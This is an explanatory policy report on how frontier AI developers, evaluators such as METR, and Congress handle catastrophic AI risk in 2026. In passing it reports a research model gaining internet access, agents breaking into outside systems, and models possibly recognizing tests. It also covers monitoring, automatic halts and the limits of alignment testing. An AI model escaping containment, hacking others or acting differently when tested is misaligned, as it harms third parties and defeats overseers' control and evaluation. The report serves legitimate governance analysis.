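Anthropic disclosed the filter problem in its *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The report raised the estimated risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across most situations, and that it would probably contain the harm from lesser kinds. It acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks, which would make their good behavior during tests weaker evidence.

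In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. They thought the risk was probably low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

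The last point matters because a clean result is weak evidence of safety if the test misses many flaws. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and a test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of such flaws and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1%. If it catches only 30%, the chance falls only to about 7%. Nobody knows the catch rate of today's alignment tests, so nobody can calculate how much a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw.

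Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report and could judge its argument better than the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

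A developer that judges a model to be low-risk because its capabilities are limited has to reassess that judgment with every stronger model. Anthropic's models already score too near the top of its best tests of research automation for those tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, had concluded that the company did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

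More access did not remove the uncertainty. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the data had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Readers of the report cannot help interpret the data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

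Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, has said the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI rewrote its internal procedures in response to its own incidents. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

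Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. Operators of nuclear plants have long written them. The developer has to explain beforehand why it is safe to continue, rather than following the usual practice of continuing until someone finds a problem. Critics can then challenge each step of the argument. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges as models become more capable.

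The procedures themselves appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. They follow a model through three stages:

- During research, the most capable models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.
- Before employees can use a model in their work, it must pass a review that includes tests of its alignment. OpenAI then monitors its behavior closely.
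- Before release, the model needs a further review, with safeguards against misuse by the public.

A central system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for specific, checkable numbers like this one. The September pause shows that OpenAI is willing to stop work, and OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

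The main weakness in the summer, however, was that OpenAI took about two months to understand its own network traffic, not the speed of the halt. The automatic stop removes that delay for one known warning sign, contact with the internet. For a sign that nobody has yet learned to recognize, a person still has to work out what it means before ordering a halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish the time it takes to build a system and the time it takes to check it. If the building time fell much faster than the checking time, outsiders would know that the checks were falling behind, even if they could not judge the checks themselves.

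A more basic limit of the reviews is that OpenAI both writes the safety argument and decides whether to accept it. METR's reading of Anthropic's risk report suggests how much a critical outsider can add to such a document.

### Knowing more and knowing enough

Developers clearly know more about their models than anyone else does. Whether they know enough depends on the task.

To be the best source of information about a model, a company only has to know more about it than others do. Only the company can keep complete records and search them promptly, so it makes sense to give it that duty. A company can report only what it has noticed, so a law could also require it to search its records regularly and send the results to someone outside the company.

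Developers should also do the first round of testing, because they can examine a model while it is still in training. Later tests by others are still useful, since the British institute and METR both found problems or raised doubts that Anthropic's own work had not settled.

Whoever sets the standard needs technical advice about which precautions are feasible and what they cost. Developers can provide it, but that does not give them a legislature's claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. Letting one company both define a threshold and judge whether it has crossed it also creates a practical danger. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research between its February and August reports. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders could more easily trust the change if someone else had approved it.

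Stopping a model requires less knowledge than allowing it to proceed. One alarming sign can justify a halt, as it did at OpenAI in September, and developers are usually the first to see it. They should have the power to stop and a duty to use it, regardless of commercial losses. Allowing a model to proceed requires confidence that a serious problem would have shown up if it existed, and METR doubts that Anthropic's methods can provide this. A regulator would not know enough either, so granting permission would still mean choosing how much uncertainty the public should accept.

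A developer's knowledge is least useful for imposing consequences. Anthropic wrote its July account in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", a software engineering practice in which colleagues reconstruct a failure without punishing anyone, so that people will speak openly about their mistakes. That is a good way to find out what went wrong. A court or regulator could use the findings, but Anthropic can't credibly decide for itself what it owes the organizations its models broke into.

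## Whether developers can afford to hold back

A developer that finds a danger in its own model still has to decide whether to delay a product that would earn it money. If it delays and its rivals carry on, it may lose customers and investors without making the public any safer. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not holding back, even though all would be better off if everyone held back.

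### A race between two developers

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B. Each can race or hold back until its safeguards are ready. The table gives invented scores for how well each does, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 3 points for holding back and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 point for holding back and 2 for racing. Racing therefore gains A one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the leading AI companies in July.

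A penalty can change the scores, but a promise to hold back does not. Suppose a developer that races has a probability p of being caught by a regulator and fined f. Racing then lowers its score by pf on average. If B holds back, A gets 4 − pf for racing and 3 for holding back. If B races, A gets 2 − pf for racing and 1 for holding back. In both cases, A does better by holding back only if pf is greater than 1.

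If the fine for racing is 10 and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is 0.5, so both developers still race. If inspectors catch 20% of violations, the expected fine rises to 2, and both developers hold back, get 3 each, and pay no fine. Better inspection stops the race without a larger fine, which is an argument for placing evaluators inside the companies.

The fines in real bills look small by this test. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $185 million a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that broke the reporting rules would owe at most $1 million a day per violation, about 0.5% of that revenue. The comparison is rough because the fine should be weighed against the extra profit from racing, not total revenue. But a company could easily decide that such a fine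 was worth paying. The bill also allows up to ten years in prison for willfully defying an order to suspend a model, a penalty that is harder to treat as a business expense.

### What the game leaves out

Real developers choose again with every new model, so they can retaliate. If A races today, B can race from then on, so A gains one point once and loses one point in every later round. The threat of this can hold an agreement together if both developers value the next round at least half as much as the current one. But each has to see what the other is doing, which is difficult when a company uses its best model only internally. Retaliation also requires a later round, and a developer that expects automated research to give the winner a permanent lead may think there won't be one.

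Developers that hold back could also benefit from a better reputation. Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. In the filing for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, Anthropic predicted that the market would reward trustworthy AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

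Foreign rivals are a problem for any national law. If Congress can fine developer A but not its foreign rival B, A holds back and gets a payoff of 1, while B races and gets 4. A would have been better off with no law. A developer with a long lead has more room to hold back. If it is six months ahead, it can wait two months and still lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have checked each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, though, and an inspector who counts chips still has to find out what they are computing.

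Legal liability works like the fine in the game, with damages as f and the chance of having to pay them as p. It fails when the damages exceed what the company can pay. Insurers might make up for this by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

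Executives may also fear the outcome itself. If A believed that its own racing added a danger it counted as a loss of more than one point, A would hold back without any fine. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Whether someone who believes that would hold back depends on how much one company's restraint reduces the danger. If B would build the same system anyway, A's restraint reduces the danger only a little, and A may race out of fear because it thinks it would be the more careful builder. Amodei makes a version of this argument in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that staying out of the field could leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

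### The promises of 2023

The game predicts that companies will break promises that carry no penalties when keeping them becomes expensive. The best evidence for testing this comes from eight commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models, protect the weights and report on safety, but no one set up a way to monitor whether they did.

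Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this figure as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports are consistent with 17%.)

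Companies were most reliable in keeping promises that also helped sell their products. All 16 published what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note the market already rewards. Only Anthropic documented a program to detect employees who might steal or sabotage a model, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they protect their model weights, and most of the commitments did not require publication. Other scores overstate what companies did. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies received credit because they made no models that generate either. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because some would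 have tested their models anyway.

Vague wording makes such promises easy to keep. The companies had promised "generally" to advance privacy and protect children, without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its services prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as compliance, and that companies publish a report on what they have done, for instance six months after signing.

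### Safety frameworks and their exceptions

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that identified the level at which a risk became intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had frameworks by the deadline. xAI had only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

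A developer gives up the most when it promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Two leading developers made such promises and have since qualified them. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

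Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the unconditional promise in its original 2023 policy to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

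Developer A reasons this way in the game, and the reasoning may be correct. But the public most needs a promise to stop when rivals are racing, and that is when these promises now lapse. The revision did lead Anthropic to begin publishing regular risk reports, and METR's reviews of them are among the few outside assessments in 2026 of how a developer applies its own framework. METR has no power to make the company act on any doubts it publishes.

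The share of computing power a developer gives to safety is another measure of its commitment. In one July week that Anthropic sampled, safety work used about 6% of the computing power the company devoted to AI research, The Straits Times reports. One week is a small sample, and some safety work depends more on staff than on computing power. Still, critics can ask for the same figure next year.

### Pauses and a shelved release

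Developers have also held back when no law required it. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a month before its September pause.

During that last pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had planned to release it in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic has delayed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Outsiders cannot easily judge such a delay, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started.

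These episodes count against a simple reading of the game, in which nobody ever holds back. But restraint was easier in these cases. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and its existing models stayed on sale. The pauses followed failures that the company could see and hoped to fix, while investigators and customers were watching. Caution also served OpenAI's commercial interests, because an agent that hacks strangers invites lawsuits and a model that deceives its users is a worse product. Nobody has yet seen what a developer would do with a model that works and sells well but endangers people who are not its customers.

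Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that a company will accept a serious loss. Anthropic would not agree to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The company was still contesting it in late October. However, Anthropic had limited how one customer could use its models without slowing their development, and a company can recover more easily from losing sales than from losing its technical position.

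### What Anthropic told its investors

A longer slowdown could cost Anthropic revenue. In its IPO filing, the company told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", The Straits Times reports.

Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace in mid-September. Within days, Anthropic was considering a release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, three people told Reuters (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay. Amodei may have meant what he wrote, even though this looks hypocritical, because a developer that sincerely preferred a shared slowdown would still race for as long as its rivals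 did. He had also written that pacing would not mean halting technical progress.

Falling behind rivals can slow a developer's revenue growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth at 45% over three months, slow by the company's own standards. He attributes this partly to a period when customers liked several of its models less and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Amodei's proposed speed limits would apply to this use of AI.

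Whether Anthropic can afford to pause depends on how long the pause lasts. According to Mowshowitz, it has $131 billion on hand, so a pause of a few weeks would not threaten its survival. But it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. If it slowed down for a year or two, it would still owe much of that money and would have fewer new products to earn it with.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law does not force it to put profit first. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The directors could therefore defend a costly delay in court. They could probably defend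 a hasty release as well, because Delaware law leaves the balance largely to them and lets only stockholders, not members of the public, sue over it.

### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

Developers that are racing each other can still want a rule against racing, because each benefits if a third party binds them both. In the game, a fine for racing that averages more than 1 point raises both scores from 2 to 3, which neither developer can achieve alone.

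On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies made this argument in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei also signed the letter.

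The signatories of the open letter wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not ask for one immediately. Anthropic had gone further in June, proposing a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

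An executive risks little by signing a letter, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company would do once a rule began to hurt its business. The letter is stronger evidence that no company will slow down alone, because hundreds of people inside competing companies, who know what their employers are doing, say they do not expect any of those companies to do so. Their doubt gives legislators reason not to rely on a single company's restraint.

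Some steps put a developer at less of a competitive disadvantage than others. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to begin by publishing who can stop a model and how long their checks take. A company that does this reveals nothing about its models' abilities and does not have to slow down, so it loses little by going first. It would lose much more by being the first to delay a training run, which is why a developer might willingly publish this information alone but insist that competitors delay too.

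### Whether developers may agree among themselves

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois urged developers to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, without waiting for Washington. They thought such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

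An agreement among AI developers to delay new models could be illegal under the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement that does nothing but limit output much as they treat price-fixing, and customers who lose money because of it can sue for three times their losses. If five developers agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for the old ones.

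A safety motive is not a dependable antitrust defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price, which the society had defended by arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Court reasoned that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Developers who argued that competition itself makes AI unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

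Some forms of cooperation carry more risk than others. Companies that share information about an attack or develop a common test can still decide for themselves what to sell and when, but an agreement on a maximum capability or a release date removes that freedom. In his September essay, Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

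Government can give that support in two ways. It can approve a particular agreement, as it did in 2020, when it let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic and gave them a legal defense against antitrust suits. Or Congress can set the limit itself by statute, which also binds companies that would have refused to sign an agreement. Developers that each obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another, so a court would have nothing to strike down under antitrust law.

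### Who should set the pace

In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), *American Prospect* journalists Wimbish and Dayen suggest that the real reason for the companies' interest in slowing down could be money rather than safety. They argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending investors' cash so quickly that a slowdown might suit them financially. They call coordination among the largest firms "cartelization" and would rather see the government use existing laws.

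Anthropic's finances only partly support this explanation. The company has spent little of the $141 billion it has raised, and Mowshowitz estimates that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. But Nolan reports that it returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. Its computing commitments also far exceed its cash, so it could have a financial reason to slow down later even if it has none today. Embedded evaluators are harder to explain as a way to save money, because they add costs and do not slow rivals.

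Developers could want a shared slowdown for both reasons, since it would spare each of them some expense and some danger. The cartel objection therefore applies even if the companies are sincere, because an agreement among today's leaders could still protect their positions and keep prices up.

Altman's decision to put off OpenAI's own IPO is similarly ambiguous. Wimbish and Dayen quote him saying he would not pursue one this year "given everything happening with safety". The delay postponed a large source of money, which suggests he takes safety somewhat seriously, but OpenAI might also have expected a poor price for its shares because its agents had just hacked outsiders.

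In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but still objects to his proposals. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. He argues that the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

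The history of the safety frameworks supports his point about revision, since both OpenAI and Anthropic gave themselves more leeway once strict promises threatened to put them at a disadvantage. His description of Amodei as trusting the industry to regulate itself is less fair. In the same essay, Amodei called on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's evaluators, and in November he asked Congress to give the government power to block training. The description better fits the essay's second step, in which developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common standards and limits.

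Defenders of voluntary steps can also argue that developers can act sooner than Congress. Anthropic could invite evaluators in September, while Congress had not passed any of the frontier bills by December. A voluntary start can prepare the way for a law, as the New York clearing house did, provided that legislators then pass one.

Karpf and the companies disagree more about who should write a binding rule than about whether one is needed. If developers set the limits rather than only advising on them, they can loosen those limits when a rival pulls ahead. A limit in a statute would stay in force until Congress changed it, even if every developer opposed it.

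## Whether Congress can write and update the law

A limit that developers cannot loosen would have to come from a statute, and many people doubt that Congress can write a good one. Their argument has three premises:

- Frontier AI changes within months.
- Congress takes years to pass a statute.
- Members of Congress and their staff lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI.

If all three are true, a federal law will probably arrive late or get the technology wrong. Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem.

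The premise about AI is correct. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI alone went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and then to GPT-6.2 Astra. The premises about Congress are only partly true. The argument also assumes that a law on frontier AI must contain details that go out of date.

### How many AI bills have passed

By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the House floor. The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) reported that none of the broad federal frameworks had cleared committee by August, five months after the White House sent lawmakers a blueprint for one.

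A few AI measures have become law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That December, the annual defense authorization act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on artificial general intelligence. Neither law regulates how companies build or release frontier models. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) notes that Congress had added no guardrails to AI development in the three years since Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought lawmakers and technology executives together to plan some.

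The House passed a bill on September 16 about how utilities charge data centers for power. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a measure on AI's electricity costs as the only action Congress could plausibly take before the November elections, and called it "relatively toothless". The Senate left Washington around the start of October, and no frontier bill had become law by December 4.

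Nearly all bills fail, so introducing one is a poor sign that a law is coming. In recent Congresses, no more than about 2% of bills have become law on their own. Members had introduced seven bills on frontier models by the fall, counting Kennedy's and both of Warner's. If each had the usual 2% chance, the probability that none would pass is 0.98⁷, or about 87%. The count is therefore weak evidence that Congress finds AI unusually hard.

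### Fast drafting and slow agreement

Congress can write a bill quickly. Obernolte and Trahan took 51 days to turn the Great American AI Act draft into the FRONTIER Act, even though they changed much of it.

Congress can also pass a technology law quickly. In 2024, the bill to force the sale of TikTok became law 50 days after it was introduced. Its sponsors had spent months preparing it, and congressional leaders attached it to a foreign aid package that most members wanted to pass. The government then put off enforcing it for about a year.

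Frontier AI bills have lacked that kind of agreement. Touchberry (2026) reported in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that lawmakers in September were "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties. Senate talks seemed close to producing a bill on September 10 but had stalled by September 29. Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators could even introduce one before the election.

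### Two objections in the Senate

Supporters of two bills tried to get around these delays by asking for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse.

On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models to have a kill switch controlled by the company. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that the requirement would reach search engines and medical software, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Fox News reported that the next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy".

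A committee could easily address Paul's worry about medical software by writing a compute threshold or another definition that excludes such products. His objection to the procedure is stronger, because a bill that passes by unanimous consent can skip the hearings and amendments in which a committee would write such a definition.

Thirteen days later, Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill for an AI Safety Board. He told senators that the bill was "as pared down as possible". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state laws, and said Congress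 must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

Warner's bill was too new to have a number, so the charge of haste is fair. But Cruz was better placed than almost anyone to give it a slower, more open hearing. He had planned a July 29 session for his committee to amend and vote on AI bills, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). In mid-September he was still calling such a session possible. He also said he was writing his own bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

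The next day, Cruz also objected to a bill from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, that would let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)). The harm it addressed takes no technical training to understand, but one senator could block the bill just as easily.

### The other places a bill can stop

After an objection, sponsors can still pursue the bill by the ordinary route, but opponents can use up more than a week even if they are going to lose. The majority leader moves to end debate on whether to take up the bill, waits a day, and then needs 60 votes. Opponents can then use up to 30 more hours for debate. The leader repeats these steps for the bill itself. If the leader starts on a Monday, the final vote may not come until Tuesday of the following week.

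Leaders are reluctant to spend that much time on a bill that may fail. As of July 21, Duball counted only 33 days left in the year when both chambers would be working, so spending seven days on one bill would use about a fifth of them. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders in September for a vote on their testing bill. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no AI proposal that was ready for a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

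The Speaker largely controls what reaches the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies could regulate themselves. Some House Democrats asked him to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported, but he had no obligation to agree. A majority of members can sign a petition to force a vote against the Speaker's wishes, but members of the Speaker's own party seldom sign one.

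A bill that passes one chamber can still fail in the other. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026, the House advanced its own version without the duty of care that the Senate wanted. Trump might also veto a bill, since he wrote in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

Most of this delay has little to do with how fast AI changes or how well members understand it. Better technical advice would not have resolved Cruz's objection to Warner's bill, because he objected to who would hold power under it. But it might have helped with Paul, whose objection was partly about which systems a mandate would cover.

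### How much technical help Congress has

A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, who together answer constituents' mail and follow every subject that comes up for a vote. Committee staff specialize more, but there are few of them. House committees cut their staff by about a third in 1995 and employed roughly 1,200 people twenty years later, or about 60 for each standing committee to cover everything in its jurisdiction.

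Congress can also turn to two research bodies. The Congressional Research Service has about 600 employees, who write reports and answer members' questions on every area of policy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team started with about 50 people and later grew to more than 100. It has studied generative AI but also covers subjects such as medical devices and nuclear waste. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half, but the final spending law did not include the cut.

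These figures support the premise about knowledge if the job is examining frontier models. Even specialists at METR and Anthropic struggled to interpret the data for METR's October assessment, and no committee could do that work with its current staff. But members do not have to examine models themselves to decide what an examiner should look for, who should hire the examiner and what happens after a bad result.

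### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own agency for studying technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created OTA in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. Committees requested studies, and OTA's staff convened panels of outside experts and interested groups to criticize the drafts. The reports set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending one. OTA published about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defense. By the time it closed, it had around 140 permanent employees and cost about $22 million a year.

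Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and closing OTA was an easy way to show that they would start with Congress. Critics said the office duplicated other agencies' work and took too long. Some conservatives also resented its skeptical reports on President Reagan's plan for missile defense in space. Congress ended its funding, and the office closed in September 1995. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it. The House proposed $6 million in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

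OTA's closure may partly explain Congress's ignorance of AI, but the complaint that OTA was slow had some basis. A major study often took 18 months or more, and by then a particular frontier model would have fallen out of use. A revived OTA would be more useful on questions that outlast any one model, such as how much it proves when a test finds no problems, or whether inspectors could verify a limit on training. It would also give members a source of advice other than the companies. When Anthropic first explained to Congress how Claude had broken into real systems, its account was too mild, and members had no technical staff whose job was to question it.

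### The House task force and its possible successors

In February 2024, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a House task force on AI with 12 members from each party. Obernolte was chair and Lieu was co-chair. That December, the task force published a report of about 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It advised Congress to legislate in steps and let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. The task force ended with that Congress in January 2025, and House leaders did not renew it.

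The members kept what they had learned. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, later wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan. Lieu, who studied computer science, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. But this expertise depends on a few people, and voters can remove them at any election.

Three ideas for replacing the task force were circulating by December 2026. Duball reports that House Democrats have discussed a new bipartisan group on AI, which could build up members' knowledge. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

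A caucus is a group of like-minded members that can hold briefings and build support for a bill, but it cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. Slotkin's model, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy created in 1946, was far more powerful. Its nine senators and nine representatives could send the same bill to both chambers, so a bill had fewer places to stall. By law, the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Over time its members came to know the subject well, but critics thought they had become promoters of nuclear power, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A joint committee on AI would probably make Congress faster and better informed, but also more reliant on the judgment of about 18 people.

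### Leaving the detail to someone else

The main reply to the pace argument is that Congress can set an aim and let an agency work out how to meet it. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to provide "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that their products worked. It left the Food and Drug Administration to fill in details such as how many patients a study needed and which statistics to use. The agency has revised those details many times, while the basic standard has lasted more than sixty years.

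In September, senators debated letting the Commerce Secretary ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). What counts as proof could change with every generation of models without a new vote in Congress.

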